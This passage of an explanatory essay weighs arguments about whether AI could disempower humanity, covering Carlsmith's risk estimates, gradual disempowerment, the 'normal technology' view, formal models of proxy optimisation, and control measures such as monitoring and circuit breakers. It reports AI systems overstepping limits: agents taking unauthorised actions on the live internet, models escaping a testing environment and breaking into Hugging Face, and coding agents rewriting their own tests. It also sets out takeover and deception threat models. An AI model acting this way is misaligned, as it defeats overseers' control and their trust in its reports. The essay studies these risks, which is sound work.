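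In the table below, the last column multiplies the probabilities as it goes.

| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Probability that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
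| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

Carlsmith published his estimate of about 5 per cent in April 2021 and called it highly unstable. In May 2022 he added a note that it had risen to more than 10 per cent. Fairly small changes in the premises' probabilities can shift the estimate this much. If the third and fifth premises each had a probability of 60 per cent instead of 40, the estimate would be nearly 12 per cent. At 20 per cent each, it would be a little over 1 per cent.

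Carlsmith's premises require less than Yudkowsky's version of the argument. He puts less weight on a very rapid rise in capabilities or on one system dominating the world. Many systems, with none in charge, could cause the damage in the fourth premise and the disempowerment in the fifth. Carlsmith also leaves room for people to recover. A trillion dollars of damage would be a very strong warning, and he thought that permanent disempowerment was less likely than not even after such damage.

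Carlsmith's fifth premise includes the claim that the loss would be permanent. He supports it by contrasting ordinary accidents with failures of systems that plan. A plane crash does great harm, but the wreckage doesn't resist the people who clear it up. A capable system that sought power would keep trying to defeat efforts to regain control. This reasoning relies on instrumental convergence.

The sixth premise is a judgement about value. Carlsmith assumes that people have reason to avoid losing power to AI systems they no longer control, but not that people should always keep power. Someone who thought humanity might flourish under such systems could accept the first five premises and still reject the conclusion.

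### Losing control without a takeover

In the gradual version, AI systems need not seize power, because people and institutions give it to them. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), an influential account of this, begins with the fact that some goals are easier to measure than others. For example, it is easier to measure whether an argument persuaded somebody than whether it helped them learn the truth. Similarly, a police force can reduce the number of reported crimes without preventing any crime.

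Societies already rely on such proxies. Companies pursue profit, and police forces try to improve crime statistics. When the numbers improve but life doesn't, people can often notice and demand a change. Christiano worried that AI would make institutions much better at pursuing measurable goals without making people equally good at noticing what the measurements had missed.

At first the results might look excellent. Companies would make more money and people would report greater satisfaction. When problems appeared, governments and companies would introduce fixes, but they would increasingly rely on AI systems to design them and judge whether they worked. Eventually people might no longer understand events well enough to steer them, though nobody could say exactly when they lost control. A country that slowed down to prevent this might fall behind its rivals economically and militarily.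 Christiano's essay also describes a more abrupt danger from systems that seek influence.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people make explicit choices, such as how to vote or what to buy, and partly because institutions have always needed people. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people pass them on. If AI systems can fill these roles instead, institutions will have less reason to care what people want.

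The process could reinforce itself as follows:

1. AI systems become better or cheaper than people at a growing range of jobs. Companies that keep human workers lose business to companies that replace them.
2. Wages make up less of the economy. People can buy less of what companies produce, so companies have less reason to make what people want. Workers also lose the power to strike, because a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers.
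3. Governments collect more of their revenue from highly automated companies and less from workers. They also use AI systems for administration, policing and defence, so they depend less on the cooperation of the public.
4. AI systems produce more of what people read and watch, and people spend more time talking to them. Ideas that favour further automation can then spread even if they don't serve people well.
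5. Automated companies use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. The new laws and opinions make it easier to automate more of the economy, which makes these companies richer.

After enough rounds of this, people may want to reverse the process and find that they no longer can. They might still be able to vote or protest, but the government would lose little by ignoring them. Food, electricity and public order might also depend on AI systems that nobody knew how to replace.

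In this version, thousands of companies and government offices could use different systems, each good at a fairly narrow job, so no single superhuman agent is needed. None of the systems would have to seek power, hide its objective or resist being switched off. They could even be aligned with their own principals. The owners of a haulage company might fully endorse a system that replaced their drivers, because otherwise they would go out of business. But nobody would have endorsed the combined result of millions of such decisions.

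The four-step argument therefore has to be adjusted to cover this case. Its first step concerns the objective of one AI system, but here the economy or the state as a whole moves in a direction that people would reject on reflection. In the third step, people still fail to correct the system in time, but for a different reason. Early on, they could change course, but any company or country that did so alone would lose a great deal. Later, they might be willing to accept that loss but lack the power to change course.

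The gradual version is also demanding, because it requires AI to replace people in nearly all the roles that give them influence. If a country still needed human engineers or soldiers, those people would keep some bargaining power, though they might not use it on everyone else's behalf.

#### The objection from ownership and aligned assistants

The main objection is that people don't have to work to stay in charge. Shareholders can live on dividends without doing anything for the companies they own, and retired people in democracies have as many votes as workers. People could own the automated companies and vote for governments that taxed those companies. They would also have their own AI assistants, which, if aligned, would surely warn them that they were about to lose their power and help them organise to keep it.

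The reply is that property and voting rights are only as secure as the institutions that enforce them. A retired person today lives in a state that still needs her children and neighbours to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Nobody knows how well these rights would last in a state that needed none of its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that aligning each system with its user would not be enough. An honest assistant might tell the owners of the haulage company that replacing their drivers was bad for society, but that they would go bankrupt otherwise. The owners could believe both and still replace the drivers.

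The reply shows that people's rights might become less secure, but not that they would disappear. A government can limit competition between haulage companies by passing one law for all of them. Competition between countries would be much harder to limit, because no government can pass laws for its rivals. The objection also seems stronger early in the process, when citizens could still use their votes to secure a share of the new wealth and to limit what governments automate.

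### How likely proponents think it is

Carlsmith chose 2070 partly because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. By late 2026, some researchers were giving similar or higher probabilities for much shorter periods.

In his statement of 9 September 2026, Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three. He said he gave the figures to convey roughly how big he thought the problem was, and that they did not come from a precise model.

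In a podcast released on 16 November, an OpenAI board member gave a new estimate of the risk of an AI takeover over the next year, calling it "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slowed down. He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen and not for OpenAI's board.

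The change since September may be smaller than it looks. Christiano was choosing between 1 and 10 per cent, and his earlier estimate of 4 per cent is already closer to 10 on a logarithmic scale. But he also cited new evidence, including hundreds of mathematical results that systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month.

When Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in September, he wrote that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI could kill all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he added that current models pose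 a low risk, and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve themselves. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning such a system.

On 28 November, Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) reported an even higher figure from Nikola Jurkovic, an AI safety researcher.

These numbers measure different things. Hubinger meant the death of all humans, while people could survive the loss of control that Christiano had in mind. The estimates also come from people who chose to work on these dangers, so they are a poor guide to what experts in general believe.

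Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the messaging could be marketing, since Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. International Business Times quotes Coxon denying that the fear is a marketing stunt. He said senior staff express more fear in private than in the press. Marketing seems an unlikely motive for a researcher who was leaving and accusing his employer of gambling with people's lives, but it could still affect what companies choose to publicise.

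In his September essay, Amodei argued for slowing down but gave no probability of extinction. He warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and that the possible damage would keep growing if AI became more powerful without the necessary safeguards. On the scale Stix and colleagues use, the botnet would probably count as a bounded loss of control, since people might eventually contain it at great cost.

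In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk from AI depends on how developers and governments act, and that the right choices could make it very small. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice, with fixed odds. In January, he had called the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling (*The Adolescence of Technology*, 2026).

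Christiano's estimates also depend on what developers do. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that he put the risk of a takeover near 50 per cent over three years if AI companies fail to take proactive steps. His September estimate was much lower, at 15 per cent, but there he took into account the possibility that companies would take such steps.

Christiano and Amodei disagree about what the companies should do. Constantin reports that Christiano wants them to stop improving their training algorithms until they have better protection against theft, which he thinks could take 6 to 12 months. If they kept going and later slowed down for safety, a rival could steal their methods and race ahead. Amodei thinks halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes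 legal limits on the speed of development instead.

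## The case that people would keep the power to correct mistakes

Many people who reject the argument accept that AI systems will make serious mistakes, but they expect humans to remain able to notice and correct them. Some base this expectation on what a machine is, and others on how companies and governments deal with new technology.

### Samuel's reply to Wiener

Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program that Wiener used as evidence, published a rebuttal in *Science* in September 1960. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from these by rules the programmer specified. Samuel allowed that a program might one day change those rules, and that one machine might design a better one, but only after someone had instructed it how to proceed.

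Even if Samuel was right that no machine will ever turn on its owner out of ambition, a machine can still ruin its owner by doing what he asked, as Wiener's bottle factory did. Samuel's own idea of subsidiary intentions describes how this can happen. The company instructs the grid agent to reduce outages, and from that instruction the agent derives the aim of loosening the safety thresholds, which the company would reject.

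Samuel also claimed that a machine produces only what people have put into it. In a sense, this is still true when developers train a system instead of writing its rules. But the claim is less reassuring when people can put behaviour into a system without knowing it.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran the same cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions. Security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", presumably after the genies in stories who grant a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. An AI can behave this way without a will of its own, so Samuel's argument doesn't rule it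 out.

### AI as a normal technology

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a much fuller case in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed societies over decades while people stayed in charge. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but don't think AI systems must therefore become powerful.

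Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment. People today are biologically similar to their distant ancestors but far more powerful, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI another such tool, and they see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people who have its help. They grant that chess is an exception, because a human partner can do little better than defer to the machine, but they expect few important tasks to be like this. For example, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

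This view disputes the second step of the argument, that the system is capable enough to reshape the world. Even a very clever grid agent could do little if the company never gave it access to the thresholds. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from gaining much power than rely on making powerful systems safe.

Critics reply that people hand power to machines all the time. In *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen (2025) cites guided missiles, trading algorithms and Dead Hand, a Soviet system for launching a nuclear counterstrike automatically if the country's leaders were dead. He also cites the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading helped to erase more than a trillion dollars in market value in 36 minutes. Narayanan and Kapoor use the same crash to support their own view, because it led to new circuit breakers, which stop trading automatically. Both uses seem fair.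 People gave the algorithms too much power and then corrected the mistake, but they could do so only because the crash left the markets and the regulators intact.

#### How much time people would have

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people adopt AI slowly where mistakes are costly. They looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most rely on statistical methods that are decades old. Newer methods can fail in ways that tests miss. One tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results depended partly on diagnoses doctors had already made.

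Even popular products may change work slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. Those figures are two years old, so they are better evidence of how adoption begins than of how far it has gone.

Slow adoption would help people at the third step, because it would give them years to discover a bad objective before much depended on the system. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot whose owner tells it to get paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible. If the robot broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, people would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let a similar system run a factory.

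The argument from slow adoption is weaker for systems still inside the companies developing them. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model had escaped an internal testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, as Klonick (2026) recounts in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*. No customer had adopted the unreleased model, so slow adoption couldn't protect Hugging Face from it.

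The same gap matters if AI systems start to speed up AI research, which can also happen before any release. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the role of automation in that research to grow gradually, with no single moment of takeoff. In August 2026 they published early evidence from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research, according to *At a glance*, a list of their selected essays. Christiano is worried about what happens once agents can do this kind of research.

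A system might also behave well in early tests only because it was waiting for more power. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an important engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a system's internal workings and use other AI systems to help detect it. Yudkowsky and Soares would doubt that methods that work on weaker systems would also work on a superhuman one, and neither side can test its view yet.

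#### Control without perfect alignment

A company could have a person approve everything its AI system does, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this rarely works. The person ends up approving everything automatically, or the company loses business to a less careful rival. They recommend methods that engineers already use elsewhere:

- Auditors check the system before deployment and at intervals afterwards.
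- Monitoring alerts people when the system departs from its expected behaviour.
- Circuit breakers stop the system when it crosses a preset limit.
- Access controls give the system only the permissions it needs for its task.
- Designers make the system's actions reversible where they can.

The electricity company could have used nearly all of these. It could have denied its agent access to the simulator, set thresholds that the agent could not change, and kept a working copy of last month's code. The agent's objective would still have been wrong, but the agent could have done far less harm. Reversible actions also bear on the fourth step, in which people can't undo the damage. So does Narayanan and Kapoor's broader policy of resilience, which includes strengthening critical infrastructure against attacks and accidents of all kinds.

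## Whether a slightly wrong objective leads to disaster

Controls like these would be less urgent if a slightly wrong objective did only slight harm. No developer can expect an AI system's objective to match its principals' wishes exactly. Employees don't share all their employer's wishes either, and this usually does the employer little harm. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, gives the example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. Such a system is misaligned but hardly dangerous. Several groups of researchers have built mathematical models to find out when a capable system would turn a small mismatch into a disaster.

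### Leaving out something that matters

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world as a list of attributes that a person cares about. The person always wants more of each, but resources are limited, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. A robot receives a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and it keeps changing the world to raise the proxy's score.

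"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. Suppose an omitted attribute were still above that value. The robot could then lower it a little, spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy includes, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final. The robot needs only a use for the resources, not any dislike of the omitted attribute.

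Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives the example of a university department that judges its research by the number of papers it publishes and ends up flooding journals with variations of the same paper. To put numbers on this, suppose the department has ten hours of research time a day. It spends $a$ hours on producing more papers and $b$ hours on making them good, and the true value of its research is $\ln a + \ln b$. The logarithms give each kind of work diminishing returns, so going from one hour to two adds as much as going from four to eight. The proxy is $a$ alone, and $b$ can't fall below 0.01 hours (36 seconds) a day.

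| Hours on quantity ($a$, the proxy's score) | Hours on quality ($b$) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 7 | 3.04 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 7 | 3 | 3.04 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

If the department starts with one hour on quantity, following the proxy improves its research until the hours are evenly split. Anyone who judged the proxy by these early results would conclude that it worked. By nine hours on quantity, the department has lost everything it gained, and moving most of the last hour does far more damage than all the earlier changes. Neth cites experiments by Gao and colleagues, who found a similar pattern when they trained AI systems against a simplified score.

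The result also depends heavily on the floor. If the university required at least two hours a day on quality, the department would end with a true value of 2.77, better than where it started. If the floor were 0.001 hours, it would end at −4.61.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the damage has no limit under a certain condition, roughly that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The true value will then eventually fall below any given level, as long as the lowest possible value of an omitted attribute is low enough.

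Neth argues that this condition is too weak to show that optimising a proxy does harm, because the floors may be high enough to prevent it. He also considers it too strong, because it excludes every case where there is a limit to how bad things can get, and proxies can fail in those cases too. He proposes instead the condition that some omitted attribute is above its floor today and that any possible world with that attribute at its floor would be worse than today's. If this condition holds, optimising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they are now.

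This condition seems plausible for humanity. People can breathe the air today, and no amount of wealth would make up for losing that. But Neth notes that the result concerns only the long run, and the model doesn't predict how quickly things would get worse. The model also stretches the idea of a slightly wrong objective, since an objective that omits only one item may omit something as essential as breathable air.

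### How much information a safe objective needs

One possible fix is to include breathable air and everything else that matters in the objective. Marklund and colleagues try to work out how much information this would take. Their threshold for a catastrophe, $V^\dagger$, lies between a lower and an upper baseline on a scale of value from −1 to 1.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate both baselines with a humanoid robot. The upper baseline, $V_0$, corresponds to a robot with an untrained neural network. It knows nothing, so it would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little harm. The lower baseline, $\bar V$, corresponds to a superintelligent robot whose objective is a random function of the images from its camera. It would do everything in its power to produce the highest-scoring images, and the resulting world might look nothing like the present one. The researchers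 expect $\bar V$ to be close to zero and $V_0$ to be well above it.

Their main theorem gives the minimum information that an objective must contain if a fully capable system pursuing it is to stay at or above the threshold:

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\left[V^\dagger\log_2\frac{V^\dagger}{q}+(1-V^\dagger)\log_2\frac{1-V^\dagger}{1-q}\right].$$

The left-hand side is the number of bits of information the proxy $\hat r$ contains about the designer's true values $r^*$. On the right, $q$ is the lower baseline plus half the standard deviation of the results around it. The attainability $p$ is the chance that a capable system would succeed if it tried to bring about the outcome that is easiest to achieve.

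With a threshold of 0.5 and $q=0.01$, the expression in brackets is $0.5\log_2 50+0.5\log_2(0.5/0.99)$, or about 2.3 bits. If even the most attainable outcome has only a one in a million chance, the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, roughly the text of a short novel. If that chance is one in a trillion, the objective needs at least 290 gigabytes or so.

The division by $p$ arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible. Marklund and colleagues explain it with a toy case in which outcomes fall into groups, and only one group will be attainable. Suppose there are a million groups and one outcome in a hundred is safe. The designer has to give enough information to find a reasonably safe outcome in every group, because the objective must be ready before anyone knows which group is attainable. In the same way, someone who recommends restaurants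 to a friend might need to list about a hundred if each is open only one night in a hundred.

#### Whether the amount is prohibitive

Even the 290 gigabytes in this example would fit on an ordinary laptop. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that for a system that writes and runs a company's code, specifying one outcome, with all its future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes. A plan covering enough outcomes might need millions or billions of terabytes.

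However, the expression in brackets in their formula depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, a designer can pick out a safe one with about seven bits, even if a full description would fill terabytes. For the expression to reach a terabyte in the toy case, safe outcomes would have to be about as rare as a run of 16 trillion heads in a row. They might be that rare, because very few of the ways to arrange matter contain living people. But Marklund and colleagues give the terabytes as an illustration and don't derive them.

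Training text should count towards the total to the extent that it contains information about what people value. Developers train large language models on trillions of words, and a trillion words of English takes up about 6 terabytes. Much of this text is repetitive or unrelated to values, so the amount of useful information is much smaller. It could still easily exceed 290 kilobytes, but it is less clear whether it could exceed 290 gigabytes.

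Text also conflicts with the theorem's assumption that the proxy contains no information about the environment beyond what follows from the designer's values. Text describes how the world works as well as what people want. If the designer could use this information to rule out most futures as impossible, the objective would need to cover fewer futures.

More information doesn't guarantee safety either. The exact reverse of the designer's values contains as much information about them as the values themselves do, and the bug in GPT-2's training illustrates this. The theorem gives the minimum information a safe objective must contain, but many dangerous objectives would contain that much too.

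#### Whether learning about one outcome helps with others

The theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, but real values are related. Someone who learns that people dislike a ten-hour blackout can safely guess that they would dislike an eleven-hour one.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups and all the outcomes in a group have the same value. The system needs to learn only one value per group. They still think the requirement would be enormous, because similar outcomes are probably about equally attainable. If so, reaching any outcome in a group may be no easier than reaching one particular outcome.

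That step looks doubtful for some groups. A capable system could almost always switch itself off, even though nobody could predict everything that would happen afterwards. If the designer valued all of those futures about equally, they would form a group with an attainability close to one, and the minimum would fall to about 2.3 bits. A system whose only objective was to switch itself off would be useless, but the example suggests that the amount of information needed for safety depends heavily on how one groups the outcomes.

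### Objectives that leave nothing out

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask whether a proxy could still be dangerous if it passed a demanding test of its resemblance to human values. Their definition of a catastrophic proxy is stricter than Marklund and colleagues' definition of a catastrophic outcome. A proxy is catastrophic only if, as a system gets better at optimising it, the true value approaches the lowest level possible in the model, which is the level the system would reach by maximising the reverse of what people wanted.

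In one example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction. People assign a value of 0.9 to both trains going straight on, 0.7 or 0.4 to only one train turning, depending on which one, and 0 to both turning, because then they crash. The agent assigns the same values to the first three settings but a value of 1 to the crash, so it will crash the trains because it values that outcome most.

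Larger junctions need a much stricter test. With 20 switches there are 1,048,576 settings, and a proxy that was wrong about only one of them could still be catastrophic, so requiring it to agree with people on 99.9999 per cent of settings would not be enough. Cross and colleagues prove a similar result for a continuous world, where the test allows small differences everywhere and large differences in a small share of cases. However strict the test, some catastrophic proxy passes it. In outline, they construct this proxy by copying the human values and adding a very narrow spike of high value at the worst possible state.

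These results show that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and call their spiked proxy "not particularly natural". They expect most natural proxies that pass a strong test to be well aligned. To estimate the danger, researchers would need to know how likely training is to produce each possible proxy. Some evidence suggests that training favours simple functions, which might make isolated spikes rare.

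Smaller errors spread across many states can also cause trouble. If a proxy overestimates some states and underestimates others, a system that searches for the highest score will tend to choose a state that the proxy overestimates. The more states it can search, the larger the overestimate it may find. A proxy's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy in the state the system chooses.

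#### Getting the trade-offs wrong

Cross and colleagues also study proxies that include every attribute people care about but trade them off differently than people do. In their example, an agent runs a restaurant and gets credit for both the number of meals it serves and the satisfaction of its customers. It can buy better ingredients and serve fewer meals, or the reverse. Some proxies of this kind still lead it to give up customer satisfaction completely.

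For example, suppose the university department's proxy includes quality but gives it somewhat too little weight, as in $0.6\ln a+0.4\ln b$. The department will then spend six hours on quantity and four on quality, for a true value of 3.18, only slightly below the best possible 3.22.

Suppose instead that the proxy is $1.01a+b$, which gives an hour spent on quality only slightly less weight than an hour spent on quantity (the difference is 1 per cent). Moving time from quality to quantity then always raises the score, so the department moves all but 36 seconds of its quality time. The true value falls to −2.30, exactly as it would if the proxy ignored quality.

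The second proxy is much worse because it has no diminishing returns. With the first proxy, quality becomes more valuable as it gets scarcer, so the department has a reason to stop sacrificing it. Whether a slightly wrong objective leads to disaster therefore depends on the kind of mistake as well as its size, since a modest error in the weights can be harmless in one objective and disastrous in another.

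Thorstad distinguishes two kinds of misalignment that might be strong enough to make a system disempower humanity. The system might treat disempowering people as far less bad than it is, or it might value something else so much that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the loss. He argues that people who expect such systems need to give separate reasons why developers would build them.

Some people hope that a system that cared even a little about humans would leave them a modest share of its resources. With the proxy $0.99\ln a+0.01\ln b$, for example, the department would still spend six minutes a day on quality. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, replies that a system with partly human values would not necessarily give even a little weight to every human value. People would flourish only if the system's most preferred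 outcome, among those it could reach, included flourishing people. A system might care about something close to human welfare, such as reports of satisfaction, and find a way to produce the reports without the people.

### Limiting or updating the objective

In all three models, the worst results come from a system that optimises as hard as possible. Marklund and colleagues show that weaker optimisation can be safe and useful. They consider a system that is penalised for departing from its default behaviour. A number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the proxy's score relative to the penalty. When $\lambda$ is zero, the system keeps to its default, and as $\lambda$ grows, it comes closer to maximising the score regardless of the penalty.

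They prove that even a proxy with very little information about the designer's values can help. As long as some default ways of acting are better than others, there is a proxy and a value of $\lambda$ that beat the upper baseline. They call this Goldilocks' Law, since too much optimisation causes catastrophe and too little achieves nothing. The department's move from one hour on quantity to five is an example. But the theorem doesn't show how to find the right amount or guarantee that the improvement will be large.

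Another way to limit optimisation is a quantilizer, a system that chooses at random from the best-scoring fraction of its options. Cross and colleagues recommend exploring this design. In a junction with 20 switches and one disastrous setting that the proxy rates highest, a full optimiser would always choose the disaster. A quantilizer that picked from the top 1 per cent of settings with equal probability would choose it about once in 10,000 attempts. This would be a great improvement, but a busy junction might make 10,000 choices in a few weeks.

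Developers already limit optimisation. They often stop training early, and they penalise a language model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself. Marklund and colleagues warn that such limits also reduce how much value a system can produce. Developers would therefore have an incentive to relax them, especially while early results were still improving.

The models also assume that the objective stays fixed, but designers can change a real objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a method in which the designer rewards whichever attributes people care about most in the current situation, and updates the list as the situation changes. In the department's case, an extra hour on a task adds more value when the department spends little time on it. If it spent one hour on quantity and nine on quality, the designer would reward quantity. Once it spent equal time on both, the designer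 could stop the system or change the proxy.

This guarantees improvement only if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with the time people need to react. If the robot could destroy a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in its score, people could guarantee against a loss only by switching it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a robot that leaves everything outside its proxy unchanged. Any increase in a suitable proxy's score would then be a real improvement, but it would be hard to build a robot that avoided affecting the many things nobody had written down.

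Neth points out that updating the proxy in this way requires people to measure how much they value each attribute in each situation. If they could do that, they might not need a proxy. He makes a more modest suggestion, that people stop whenever things start to get worse and then look for a better proxy. This requires only a sense of whether life is improving. It might work well for a department whose research declines over several years, but less well for harm that people can't see until it is complete.

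Marklund and colleagues likewise consider continuous learning of human preferences promising. Designers could give feedback as they watched the system act, the system could ask about outcomes it was unsure of, and it could learn from its surroundings what people want. Their theorem about the minimum amount of information doesn't cover such a system, so *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* supports a narrower conclusion than its title might suggest. The danger it describes comes from fixing an objective in advance and then optimising it very capably.

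### Reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation

Experiments have repeatedly produced systems with objectives their designers didn't want. In reward hacking, the score is faulty. Thorstad describes an agent whose designers rewarded it for having as few visibly unwatered tomatoes as possible. It learned to put a bucket over its head so it couldn't see any. Researchers rewarded another system for the height of the bottom face of a red Lego brick, hoping it would stack the brick on a blue one. It learned to turn the red brick over instead.

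In goal misgeneralisation, the score may be fine, but the system learns an objective that matches it only in the situations it met during training. One example is the agent that ignored a coin and went to where the coin used to be. Thorstad describes another agent that learned to open chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. A third agent learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful. In new places, it kept chopping as fast as it could and cut down all the trees.

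Such results are strong evidence that systems can acquire the wrong objective, but much weaker evidence that the wrong objective would be disastrous. Marklund and colleagues grant that most known examples of reward hacking are harmless. Thorstad adds that no known case of goal misgeneralisation comes close to the kind that would make a system disempower humanity, and that many known cases involve very simple systems. He expects such mistakes to become rarer as systems become more capable and train on a wider range of situations.

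More recent evidence of reward hacking comes from much more capable systems. Marklund and colleagues cite reports by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2026) that coding agents modify the tests of their own work to get better results. Cross and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues (2025) as evidence that reward hacking can occur even when an aligned model supervises the system. The problem has therefore not disappeared as systems have become more capable, although changing a software test is far from a catastrophe.

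The evidence on goal misgeneralisation in language models is harder to interpret. The closest equivalent may be emergent misalignment, in which narrow training also has unexpectedly broad effects. It is some evidence against the hope that broad training prevents strange generalisation, since the affected models had already learned from enormous amounts of text. But researchers produced the effect by training them on deliberately bad examples, and it has not led to anything like the pursuit of power over humanity.

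### Understanding a wish and being moved by it

In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell illustrates a wrong objective with a superintelligent system that people ask to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within hours it reads all the biomedical literature and comes up with millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it has given every living person several kinds of tumour, because this is the fastest way to test the compounds.

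A common objection is that no superintelligent system would misunderstand the request so badly. Thorstad put the example to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which he notes was far from the best model available. He asked what it would do as a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours. It refused, saying its goal would be to save lives and reduce suffering, and it would not want to cause unnecessary harm.

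Thorstad argues that examples like Russell's would be plausible if people had to write a system's goals as simple formulas, but that language models can recognise what else people care about even when a goal is badly worded. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make a related argument in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*. A language agent is a system that repeatedly calls on a language model to plan and carry out tasks. Its goals are stored in ordinary language, so people can read them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think such agents behave as if they have beliefs and desires of a familiar kind, and that this helps with both reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation. They conclude that language agents significantly reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe.

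The usual reply is that a system can understand what people want without wanting it too, just as a fraudster can understand honesty. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* presents the disagreement as an imagined dialogue. One side says that language models turned out to be fairly safe and do what people intend, so Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues should worry less. The other side replies that the difficulty was always getting an AI to care about human values, and that GPT-4 might understand them without caring.

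Thorstad's test can't settle this. A model that cared about people would refuse to give them tumours, but so would a model that had only learned which answers people approve of. Thorstad notes that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would gain little by announcing its plans. The test also only has the model say what it would do, without giving it a task in which the harmful option would earn a higher score. Some coding agents cheat by rewriting their tests, even though they probably understand that the tests are there to check their work.

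Understanding could still help. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that today's systems begin by learning from a vast amount of human writing, so they need to understand ideas such as honesty and harmlessness very early, before later training shapes much of their behaviour. That training may be able to build on a concept the system already has, which could be easier than teaching it the concept and the motivation together. Someone can understand honesty without being honest, so this could fail, but that doesn't show that it usually will.

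Developers can also use a model's understanding to judge another system's plans, whether or not the model cares about people. A judge like GPT-4o would presumably give Russell's cancer plan a very low score, so a system trained against that judge would have little reason to adopt it. The judge's score would be a far better proxy than a count of cured patients, but a sufficiently capable system might still find a bad plan that the judge scored highly.

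## Whether a capable agent would prevent its own correction

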